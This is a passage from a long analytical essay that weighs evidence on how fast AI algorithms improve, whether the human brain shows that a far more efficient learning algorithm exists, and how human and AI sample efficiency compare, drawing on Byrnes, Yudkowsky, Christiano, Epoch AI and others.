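**Changes to the core learning method.** He regards the transformer, with well-chosen settings, as a very important idea. He thinks all the changes since 2018 have together brought probably less than a 10× improvement, or about 30 percent a year. He allows 2× to 3× for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5× for five other changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and another 2× for newer tricks they did not examine.

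**Longer context.** The context window is the amount of text a model can process at once. Early transformers ran short of memory on long passages, and later designs needed less. Byrnes thinks this improvement was very important but doesn't know how to quantify it.

**Optimisation for particular hardware** means rearranging a computation so that chips spend less time idle, or storing numbers with fewer digits. Byrnes thinks this could make a careless first attempt perhaps 20× more efficient, and that even months later engineers could gain perhaps another 3×. The gains are limited because a chip cannot be more than 100 percent busy and a number cannot take up less than one bit. Engineers must also redo this work for each new generation of chips, so much of their effort goes into maintaining efficiency.

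Companies improve their training data by paying experts to write material and using AI to produce more. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that better data accounts for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress.

Byrnes thinks efficiency, in the sense of "the same result for less compute", poorly describes changes such as reasoning, image input, tool use and training from human ratings, because they let models do new things.

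He then checked the breakdown against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 Google chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour, or about $43,000. Training nanochat takes three hours on eight H100 chips and costs $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, halving roughly every nine months.

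| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Optimisation | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |
| **Together** | **600×** |

If this is right, improvements to the learning algorithm itself amount to only 26 percent a year. But Byrnes chose the four numbers to fit a known total, and many other splits would also give 600, so the check shows only that his account could be true.

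A newer experiment tests part of it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025 and up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest scale, six years of better recipes were worth 3.7× and six years of better data were worth 12×. Byrnes's guesses of 5× and 8× were reasonably close, though the experiment suggests an even larger role for data.

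However, the gains do not simply multiply. Patel and Han found that the 2025 recipe and data together improved on the 2019 pair by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 3.7× and 12× would give 44×. If the same overlap applied to nanochat, cheaper hardware and optimisation would have to supply about 40× of its saving, compared with the 15× Byrnes allows. This is only a rough guide, because the two comparisons use different tests and training setups.

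Patel and Han also caution against dismissing work on models. They think its main value lay in making large training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Experiments with small models can't detect that benefit. But careful filtering of data may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text as well.

### Estimates of much faster progress

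Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4× a year. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers", often small (about 1.2×), sometimes 2×, and occasionally 10×. Byrnes replied that 4× a year for seven years would compound to about 16,000×, which he considers absurd for work on one basic design.

Amodei, though, gave 4× a year as the current rate. He put the 2020 rate at 1.68× and said it had probably risen a lot since. If it rose steadily from 1.68× to 4× over seven years, the total gain would be about 800×. Byrnes thinks Amodei must mean at least 3,000×, because three of the largest multipliers would already combine to 1,000×.

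Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. Suppose a company's chips do useful work 60 percent of the time. The company buys more chips, which have trouble communicating, and the figure falls to 40 percent. Engineers then bring it back to 60. The company has only kept its efficiency steady while buying more compute, but someone could call the recovery a 1.5× algorithmic gain. A forecaster who counts both the new chips and the 1.5× counts the same gain twice. The number could plausibly be inflated this way, though Byrnes admits that Amodei knows far more than he does about what happens inside a leading company.

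Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, makes a higher estimate still. Counting all stages of training, he guesses that progress is around 10× a year, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2× and 50×. He includes improvements in data, so his estimate differs less from Byrnes's than it first appears to. But Ho is suspicious of his own figure. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient, even though the two models' algorithms look fairly similar to him.

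Distillation could explain some of the apparent gains in efficiency. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability and took only 3 percent as much compute to train. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so distillation looks like an efficiency gain of more than 30×, even though the small model could not have existed without the large one.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it estimates how quickly the minimum training compute needed to reach each level of ability has fallen. The median across levels is 16× a year, and a weighted average is about 60×. Aaron Scher, who did the analysis, forecast 20× for the following year, with an 80 percent interval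 from 2× to 200×.

These lines rest on very few models. At one level of ability, the method gives an efficiency improvement of 30,000× a year. Anson Ho points to an even odder case, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and reached similar performance with about a fifth of the compute. If that happened every month, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or over 200 million, each year. More likely, some developers use compute less efficiently than others. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at the tests, and many use more compute on each answer, which training compute doesn't include.

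Even if the 60× figure is right, it measures how quickly others can repeat existing work with fewer resources. They can learn from the leader's published methods and train on its outputs. The first team to build an AGI would have nobody to copy, so the figure is weak evidence of how few resources that team would need. It is more relevant to how quickly others could follow.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), another study by Gundlach and colleagues, finds that the price of using a model at a given level of performance falls 5× to 10× a year. Byrnes says the study puts the drop at about 3× a year after accounting for competition and cheaper hardware. He thinks most of that remaining drop comes from distillation, because small models learn from the best models and improve as those do.

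More recent work has not settled the rate of efficiency progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) combined four estimates and got about 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli focused mostly on the compute needed to run a model, and found that existing estimates of the rate differ by an order of magnitude.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain a year |
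|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data for small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Initial training, extrapolated to large scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Tadepalli | Four estimates combined, chiefly of running costs | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | Initial training, from published models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Amodei | Personal guess for 2025 | 4× |
| Epoch AI | Personal guess for all training, including data | 10× |
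| MIRI | Catching up with abilities already reached, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

### Reasoning models as a test case

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. This kind of training is the closest recent AI has come to a new method arriving suddenly, but most of the estimates above cover it poorly or not at all.

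In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the value of reasoning training. Anson Ho and a co-author fitted a curve to the test scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their training compute, then used it to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would have needed to match o1. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much as OpenAI had used for GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20 percent to the compute. Results on two sets of mathematics problems, and for Anthropic's Claude models, also centred on about 10 times, though individual estimates for Claude ranged from 1 to 100 times.

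That may be more than the transformer was worth on the same tests. But only about half the gain came from the training. The other half came from letting the model think for longer, which makes each answer more expensive. With extended thinking switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as much text as without it. The gain was also uneven. About a tenth of the tests Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement, and the method helped most in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. (Whether RLVR teaches new abilities or brings out existing ones is a question for the later discussion of LLMs' limits.)

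A tenfold gain equals a little over two years of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate of 2.8× a year, or one year at Anson Ho's later guess of 10× a year. Both are small compared with the jumps of 100 years or more that AI Impacts counted as large.

The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's o1 within months, apparently with less training compute. Anson Ho thinks ordinary software progress makes this less surprising, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation. As Hanson would have expected, OpenAI's lead in the new method did not put it far ahead of its rivals. But a team that kept its method secret and released nothing would be harder to copy.

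Reasoning models seem to have changed the trend. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models' scores on its combined index of many tests rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, which began growing 40 percent faster in October 2024. Scores on Epoch's index sped up several months before the reasoning model o1 appeared, so reasoning cannot be the whole cause. Progress on both measures became faster without a sudden jump to a new level.

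Much of the later improvement came from doing more of the same training. SemiAnalysis's *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months OpenAI's gains came from scaling up reinforcement learning and from other work after the initial training. Reasoning training also needed a capable model to begin with. Anson Ho thinks it would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, even if somebody had thought of it then.

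### What the record says for each side

The small number of important ideas favours Yudkowsky and Byrnes. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, one new design and one corrected rule produced most of a gain of over 3,000×, and training models to reason added perhaps another 10×. Years of smaller changes to the core method produced a combined gain of less than 10×. That looks more like the ten or so deep insights Yudkowsky spoke of than Hanson's thousands of small ones. Byrnes goes further and argues that researchers soon get close to the best that any given approach allows. He uses this to support a short path from first success to superintelligence.

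The small insights Hanson describes are easier to find in the rest of the work, where thousands of people collected and filtered text, wrote training problems, and kept ever larger groups of chips running together. Byrnes replies that a human-like learning algorithm would not get its abilities from training data, so most of this work would be unnecessary. If he is wrong, a small team would have to do a great deal of it or use other people's results.

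The dependence on scale is a more direct obstacle for a small team. Gundlach and colleagues warn that transformative ideas may look modest in small experiments, and some might even make small models worse. A group that could afford only small experiments might discard the right idea. Even Kaplan's group, which was well funded, made its mistake partly for this reason.

But most of the evidence for weak gains at small scale comes from models trained with 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, far less than the roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP in Byrnes's scenario. Byrnes's figure is slightly above the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate the transformer's advantage at 352×. Even at 2017 compute levels, they put it at about 77×. Scale dependence is therefore a much greater problem for Yudkowsky's 2008 desktop computer than for Byrnes's ten modern data-centre chips.

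The size of the gain Byrnes needs is a harder problem for his argument. Matching GPT-4 with a thousandth of its compute would require a 1,000× gain in efficiency, nearly three times the transformer's estimated advantage in 2023, and his algorithm would have to do far more than match GPT-4. The history of machine learning makes it believable that one new idea could be very valuable, but it contains no single gain that large. Byrnes therefore has to rely on the human brain as evidence that such an algorithm is possible.

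## Whether the brain shows that a better learning algorithm exists

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes offers the human brain as an existence proof, an example that shows something is possible. His argument has six steps.

1. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is the main source of human intelligence. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and it works as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings.
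2. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the human genome, which is rather small.
3. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees.
4. That one design, without modification, went on to produce farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah.
5. Nobody knows how the cortex works. Researchers have dozens of theories about what its layers do, but the theories conflict and the simulations based on them are toys. Anyone with a correct and complete theory could build a simulation that reasons and invents as people do.
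6. A powerful learning algorithm is therefore waiting for someone to discover it.

Byrnes adds that a reader who doubts the claim about the cortex can still accept the rest of his argument, because the genome limits the design of the whole brain.

Brains are physical objects and some of them have learned to do science, so it is hard to dispute that some physical process can. But for a small team in a basement to build one, the process has to be simple enough to write down, and someone has to be able to find it within the next few decades. It also has to differ from present methods, or the large AI companies would already have it.

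### One algorithm across the cortex

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes says he thinks that more than 90 percent of the brain by volume learns from scratch, meaning that it produces nothing useful until it has learned something. This includes the cortex and striatum (together about 80 percent of the brain) and the cerebellum (another 10 percent). The main exceptions are the brainstem and hypothalamus, which run built-in behaviour from birth. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to one that makes the animal run.

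Learning from scratch still relies on the genome for the rules by which connections change, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns. Byrnes says that even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would count as learning from scratch, so a random start doesn't by itself make the design simple. To argue that the design is simple, he relies on cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs much the same algorithm.

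Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the idea that the neocortex runs a single learning algorithm as popular among neuroscientists, because the neocortex, the newer and larger part of the cortex, has a fairly simple and consistent structure even though it handles most complex thought. One algorithm could plausibly learn vision, language and planning from different inputs, since transformers can learn to produce text, images or music. Byrnes adds that the older, three-layered cortex shades gradually into the six-layered neocortex. It's easy to see how evolution could adjust the settings of a single algorithm, but hard to see how it could turn one algorithm into an unrelated one through small steps that all work.

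Brain regions may also divide up their work less strictly than textbooks suggest. The University of Sussex reports a study by Miguel Maravall in which neurons in sensory areas also helped to process the meaning of a stimulus and plan a response. That fits the idea of a uniform cortex, though regions could share a task and still work in different ways.

However, cell types, wiring and the number of layers do vary across the cortex, and in 2016 one group distinguished 180 areas. Byrnes regards these differences as different settings of one algorithm. But if people need the right settings in 180 areas to think as they do, the settings are a large part of the design. He replies that AI researchers could copy them from the neuroscience literature, and that many are unnecessary, since some infants recover fully from brain damage and some people without a cerebellum live independently and hold down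 jobs.

Other researchers think the cortex contains much more built-in circuitry. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker believe that natural selection gave it specialised modules. Some AI researchers compare evolution to the initial training of an LLM, which would mean that a newborn's cortex already has useful abilities. If these researchers are right, a small team that copies the brain's learning rule will also need a substitute for what evolution built in.

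Studies of newborns could help settle this. In 2023 Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. Byrnes cites them but warns that such evidence is hard to interpret. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, because babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. A three-month-old has also had about four million waking seconds to learn, and learning may begin in the womb.

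Byrnes finds stronger evidence in granule cells, tiny neurons that seem to mix incoming signals in random combinations. The cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half the neurons in the brain. If the mixing is random, no signal's meaning is fixed in advance, and the cells that receive the result have to learn it. This is a good argument about the cerebellum, but only some areas of the cortex have granule cells, and the most direct evidence of random wiring comes from genetically identical fruit flies, whose equivalent cells connect differently from one fly to another.

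Most of Byrnes's confidence comes from years of using these assumptions to explain facts about the brain without reaching a dead end, which others can't easily check. He also says he is unsure whether his view is mainstream, since few neuroscientists have asked the question in this form. Much of the cortex is probably a general learner, but the evidence for a single simple algorithm is considerably weaker.

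### What the genome can limit

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome can hold about 750 megabytes. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and, by a common estimate, 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a plain list of where every connection leads would take up about 450 million megabytes, some 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold.

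So the genome can store only rules for growing a brain and changing it through experience, not the wiring of an adult mind. This supports Byrnes's plan of copying the learning algorithm and letting it produce the complexity, as developers do when they train a neural network.

But the same calculation shows very little about how simple the rules are. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that a 30-page guide could convey much of the core of a modern LLM. At 2,500 characters a page, the guide would take up 75 kilobytes, a ten-thousandth of the genome's capacity. A learning algorithm a thousand times as long would fill only a tenth of it. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, so the true limit is lower. Another commenter put the relevant part at about one megabyte, but pointed out that people may still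 need a long time to understand it.

A short stretch of DNA can also have complicated effects. *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* compares the genome to a program in a high-level language, where a few lines can do a lot by calling on existing parts. A small genetic change might copy an existing brain structure, or merge two of them, without describing them. The result is then much harder to understand than the length of the instructions would suggest.

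Byrnes accepts some of this. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he argues that brains probably do some useful things in ways that nobody could realistically work out. He bases this partly on a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a programmable chip. Byrnes thinks an AI developer can ignore the brain's most obscure tricks, but this is true only if human intelligence doesn't depend on them.

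Byrnes's best argument that the brain doesn't rely on countless special-purpose parts is that humans invented quantum mechanics, which is wildly different from anything our ancestors had to deal with. He can imagine a learning algorithm working this out from broad principles, such as that patterns tend to recur and that things are often made of other things, but he can't imagine a collection of special-purpose parts doing so.

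### From chimpanzees to people

Yudkowsky puts great weight on how little separates people from chimpanzees, a comparison he and Christiano discussed at length online (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's "tech" but less than 10 percent of its impact on the world. Natural selection never trained any animal in the physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed to build a nuclear plant, yet brains that evolved for chipping hand axes, making water pouches and outwitting other people can do all three. Since natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, Yudkowsky concludes that a small change to a chimpanzee's brain can open up a vast range of skills at once.

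Christiano had already answered this in 2018. He argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology and science because natural selection wasn't favouring those abilities, so simple changes that would have greatly improved them could go unused for millions of years. Passing on knowledge greatly benefits a group but does very little for the individual who teaches. Scott Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales will leap when it finally does, but a company that cared about profit would have done so much earlier. Christiano thinks AI developers, by contrast, have been trying to make AI useful all along.

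In this reply, Christiano concedes much of what Byrnes needs at this stage. He allows that simple changes to an ape's brain may have brought enormous new abilities, but he doubts that AI researchers will overlook changes of that kind for long. Yudkowsky calls the reply an argument from ignorance, because it shows that AI development differs from evolution but not that the difference will make progress smooth. He grants that progress should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for general ability.

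Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, assessed the dispute in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. Christiano's argument depends on both claims. If they are independent, there is a 15 percent chance that both are true. Ngo still called the argument plausible, though "far from fully convincing", and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because many other factors affect its speed.

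To explain the first estimate, Ngo suggests that culture may not be much use to an animal until its other abilities are good enough. He cites work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on how accurately learners copy a skill. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying it correctly, the skill passes through about 10 learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95 percent, the average is about 20. A slight improvement in memory or attention could therefore make knowledge last twice as long. That would help explain a sudden human leap without requiring a new learning algorithm.

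Ngo's doubts about the second condition are more favourable to Byrnes. He notes that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. He also points out that people design a neural network only in outline and leave the details to training, so their intuitions are a poor guide to what the network lacks.

Quintin Pope gives culture an even larger role. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he argues that in other species, only genes carry information from one generation to the next. People also pass on what they learn, so human abilities can grow much faster than genes change. If this explains the leap, LLMs already have the main benefit, because they train on what people have written. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* replies that Pope's account of evolutionary history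 is misleading. Some other animals, including chimpanzees, also learn from one another, so something must still explain why human culture grew so much further.

One of Byrnes's examples suggests that people can do more than absorb what others know. Children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one, Nicaraguan Sign Language. He says an LLM trained on text with no grammar would not spontaneously produce any. But people who believe in innate modules can take this as evidence that some grammar is built into the brain.

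Pope's argument does weaken one step of the existence proof. Science took many people thousands of years to produce, with each generation starting from what the last had learned. A human brain that grew up alone would invent very little. The brain's algorithm is clearly good enough to take part in that process, but it is less clear how much of the achievement is due to the algorithm.

### Whether machine learning has already found it

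Byrnes is right that the cortex is still poorly understood. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute says many scientists would consider understanding how it works a breakthrough of the highest order. The Allen Institute's *Attempting the impossible* reports that in 2025 more than 150 researchers completed a reconstruction of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, the largest and most complex of its kind.

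However, researchers may have found the brain's algorithm without recognising it. A commenter on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* made this objection, quoting Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Living neurons cannot learn in quite the way artificial ones do, so the same algorithm might look unfamiliar in a brain.

Developers train neural networks by backpropagation, which measures the error in a network's output and works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to it. The backward pass needs the strengths of the forward connections, and biological neurons have no obvious way to supply them. Quanta Magazine (2021) described three methods that might achieve something similar in a brain. One is predictive coding, in which each part of the brain predicts its input and learns from its mistakes. Researchers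 later showed that predictive coding can approximate backpropagation. A commenter on *Predictive coding has been unified with backpropagation* warned that the success of backpropagation is not evidence that brains use any particular version of predictive coding.

Recent work has made the proposed mechanisms more specific. Randall O'Reilly's textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* (2026) suggests that the neocortex represents a prediction and, a moment later, the actual outcome. The change in activity between the two would give the error, so the brain wouldn't need separate neurons to carry it. A model from a University of Oxford team led by Kevin Nejad links the layers of the cortex to self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its own input, as an LLM does with text. The model makes testable predictions, but it doesn't yet show that brains learn this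 way.

Researchers have also compared what brains and networks learn. *Unsupervised models of the brain* (2021) describes a study by Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues, who trained image networks without human labels and used them to predict the responses of neurons in the visual areas of primates. These networks did at least as well as the best ones trained with labels. Infants see far fewer labelled pictures than a network trained on labels does, so the result removed one reason to think that brains and networks learn differently. But two learners can arrive at similar results by different methods, because both pick up regularities in the same kinds of images.

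Together, these results make it fairly plausible that the cortex and artificial networks share a basic principle: adjusting a great many connections to reduce prediction errors. If so, what remains to be discovered might be a better arrangement of familiar methods. A commenter who has modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, thinks the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and that LLMs mainly lack counterparts to the deeper structures. On this view, AGI will be an LLM with additions. Byrnes thinks the undiscovered method is in the cortex itself, and that AI researchers already know about most of what the other parts do and use it where it helps.

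The critic who quoted Millidge also pointed out that the rival architectures RWKV, Mamba and xLSTM (an updated form of the LSTM that transformers replaced) perform about as well as transformers but not much better. That suggests they share a limit, and that most further gains will come from scale. Another commenter replied that the limit might come from training networks by backpropagation to predict text, as developers do with all these architectures. A method that learned in some other way might not have the same limit.

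Developers got a wide range of abilities out of LLMs with a fairly simple training method. This supports Byrnes's view that a simple algorithm is behind human intelligence, but it weakens the case that the algorithm must be one nobody has found. Byrnes argues for a different algorithm by pointing to things people can do and LLMs cannot, such as building a large company without help and, perhaps, learning from much less data.

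### How many ideas the brain contains

Greenblatt's main objection is that a simple core can still take years to find. Researchers needed many years to arrive at today's LLMs, even though 30 pages would cover much of how they work. He also thinks the brain is far more complex than an LLM.

Byrnes answers that people overestimate the brain's complexity. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* he compares an adult brain to a trained network, whose neurons respond to a wide variety of things that no human designed. The algorithm that trained the network is much simpler than the network itself. Greenblatt was not persuaded. He thinks that even the parts of the brain that learn from scratch are probably far more complex than an LLM's algorithm, and that a brain simplified to that level would perform much worse. Neither has a measurement to settle this, and the genome is consistent with both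 views.

Another commenter tried to estimate the number of ideas from how evolution works. Natural selection improves a design in small steps, and each step normally has to be useful when it appears. So the brain probably combines many separately useful innovations, and the commenter used 20 as an example. The genome could easily hold that many, and the six layers of the cortex alone might account for six. If each is hard to discover, finding a few might give researchers a weak or very expensive AGI and still leave a lot of work to do.

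The commenter acknowledged that one innovation might still provide most of the benefit. Yudkowsky similarly argues in his exchange with Christiano that a system with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, by his account added only a little to existing methods, but it far outperformed earlier programs.

People may also discover the parts in a different order from the one in which the parts evolved. Engineers developed the steam engine by building a series of cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. The commenter who made this comparison added that rats might already have every fundamental insight. Later evolution may then have solved practical problems of larger brains, such as blood supply, whereas an AI developer can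 buy more chips.

Twenty is much closer to Yudkowsky's ten or so deep insights than to Hanson's thousands of small ones. Some of the 20 may already be in use. Byrnes lists several methods found in both brains and AI, including learning from the difference between expected and actual rewards. The existence proof doesn't show how many remain or how hard each will be to find. It also doesn't show that the next paradigm will resemble the brain. Greenblatt thinks that is less than 50% likely even if AGI turns out to be very different from LLMs. Byrnes thinks researchers might understand the brain's learning algorithms well enough to build AGI within five years, or might need a hundred.

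## Whether people learn from less data than AI does

If the brain uses a much better learning algorithm than LLMs do, people should learn more from the same amount of experience, and they seem to learn vastly more. Samuel Knoche tried to explain away most of this gap in a June 2026 essay, *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, and Byrnes replied in the comments. They disagree about whether the gap points to an undiscovered algorithm and whether closing it would take more or less computing power.

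### How large the gap looks

A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers have covered 10 billion miles with its driving software switched on. At 30 miles an hour, 30 hours of lessons would cover 900 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven over 200,000 times as far as the teenager.

The figures for games are similar. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, began by imitating 971,000 human games, about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game. Knoche calculates from DeepMind's training details that AlphaStar then played the equivalent of 13,300 years against versions of itself. A person can become competitive in well under a year.

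A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. At about 1.3 tokens per English word, that is about 130 million tokens, the pieces into which text is split for a model. Developers trained several recent open models on 15 trillion to 40 trillion tokens, between 115,000 and 310,000 times as much language.

Published estimates of this ratio vary widely. Knoche puts it at roughly four orders of magnitude, or 10,000, but his own figures imply a higher ratio. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, says it is close to a million. He assumes that people take in about 200 million tokens by adulthood and that the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Training on ten trillion tokens would give a ratio of 50,000, and a ratio of a million would require 200 trillion. The child's total is also uncertain. Recordings of children under four suggest that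 they hear a few million adult words a year, so a 12-year-old may have heard well under 100 million.

### What a learner already knows

Knoche's first explanation is that these comparisons set an experienced learner against one that starts from nothing. By the first driving lesson, a teenager has spent 16 years seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do, or about 93,000 hours at 16 waking hours a day. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's 200 million miles would take 6.7 million hours, only about 70 times as long as the teenager's experience, though Tesla's 10 billion miles would still take about 3,600 times as long. These estimates are crude because most of childhood has little to do with driving, and the companies also train in simulation and may not train on every mile their cars drive.

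A video game experiment shows how much prior knowledge can matter. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) gave 40 people a small platform game without instructions. The players finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 inputs. A reinforcement learning program designed for games with rare rewards needed about 4 million.

The researchers then built a larger game with a key, a door, ladders, spikes and an enemy, and paid 120 people to play each version. In the original, players took 1.8 minutes on average and died 3.3 times. When plain blocks replaced the familiar objects, players took 4.3 minutes. When decoy blocks also hid which places were worth visiting, they took 7.7 minutes. When all these visual cues were hidden together, players averaged 20 minutes and 40 deaths, and moved around almost at random. So many gave up that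 the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues ran the learning program on altered versions of the small game. Most of the changes made no significant difference to the program, but it needed nearly twice as many steps when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, probably because its network had a built-in tendency to treat similar images similarly.

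Hiding the cues made people about 11 times slower, whereas the program had needed about 1,300 times as many inputs as people. These figures can't be directly compared because they come from different games, as the program could not solve the larger one. The players also still had a lot of useful knowledge, such as that things fall and what the arrow keys do. When the researchers reversed gravity and scrambled the keys as well, they found the game extremely hard themselves, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times. Prior knowledge clearly explains a large part of human speed in games like this, but the experiment doesn't rule out that people also have a better learning method.

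Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's driving lessons with all of Waymo's data. For a fair comparison, he imagines giving a general learning method the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours in a real car. He says that no existing method would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he thinks somebody would have used it already, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

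Knoche replied that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing system has perhaps a 60 percent chance of matching human drivers after about two years of varied real driving. That is much more driving than 30 hours, though much less experience than 18 years. The system would need over 1,000 times as much memory as Tesla's in-car computer, which Knoche considers a major reason companies do not build cars this way. But Knoche also accepted that researchers are still missing a few ideas about how to make learning from experience carry over to new situations. The remaining disagreement is about how exotic those ideas will be.

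Patel raises a different problem for the argument from prior knowledge. An LLM that has already read most of the internet still needs a lot of help to learn each new skill. Companies hire hundreds of specialists to write examples for one kind of task, such as turning old files into polished Word documents, and in reinforcement learning a model may attempt a single problem hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person can learn another programming language with far less help.

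On the other hand, an LLM can often use a new notation after seeing one example, or an unfamiliar programming library after reading its manual once. Researchers call this in-context learning. Knoche takes it as evidence that networks learn quickly once they have a good base of knowledge, though the model loses what it learned this way when the conversation ends.

### Data from the other senses

Children see, touch and move while they hear words, so their data include far more than words. Knoche estimates how much more, using a cautious version of a calculation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Each eye sends signals along about a million nerve fibres, and measurements on guinea pigs suggest that a fibre carries about 10 bits a second. Knoche adds only a fifth for the second eye, because both eyes see nearly the same scene, which brings the total to 12 million bits a second. By age 12, after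 200 million waking seconds, a child's brain would have received 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.

A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information each, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this measure, the child has received about 15 times as much data as the LLM. Much of the child's data is repetitive, and Knoche's estimate allows for only some of the repetition. Patel values a person's sensory experience up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would mean the LLM has received hundreds of times as much data as the person. There is no agreed way to convert sight into tokens, so even which of the two has received more data depends on the method of counting.

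Byrnes thinks this misses what makes people intelligent. He believes that over 99 percent of the brain's sensory data is visual, yet people born blind, and people who are both deaf and blind, are basically as capable as anyone else at tasks that don't require the missing senses. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer words than hearing people. Byrnes also says that a fair count must include the pictures in an LLM's training data as well as the text.

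This is a strong objection to the idea that people are intelligent because they see so much, but it doesn't justify comparing people and AI on words alone. A deafblind child still explores by touch and finds out what happens when she pushes, drops or bites something. Another commenter on Knoche's essay noted that people can seek out the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, whereas an LLM in its initial training is trained on whatever text comes next. A small amount of well-chosen experience might teach as much as a lot of passive viewing. If so, human sample efficiency would depend partly on how people gather data, which AI developers could copy.

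### Practice inside a model of the world

Another way to learn from little experience is to imagine more of it. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system learns to predict the results of its actions, then uses those predictions to plan or practise. Knoche thinks the brain probably does something similar, and that this is an important part of what LLMs lack.

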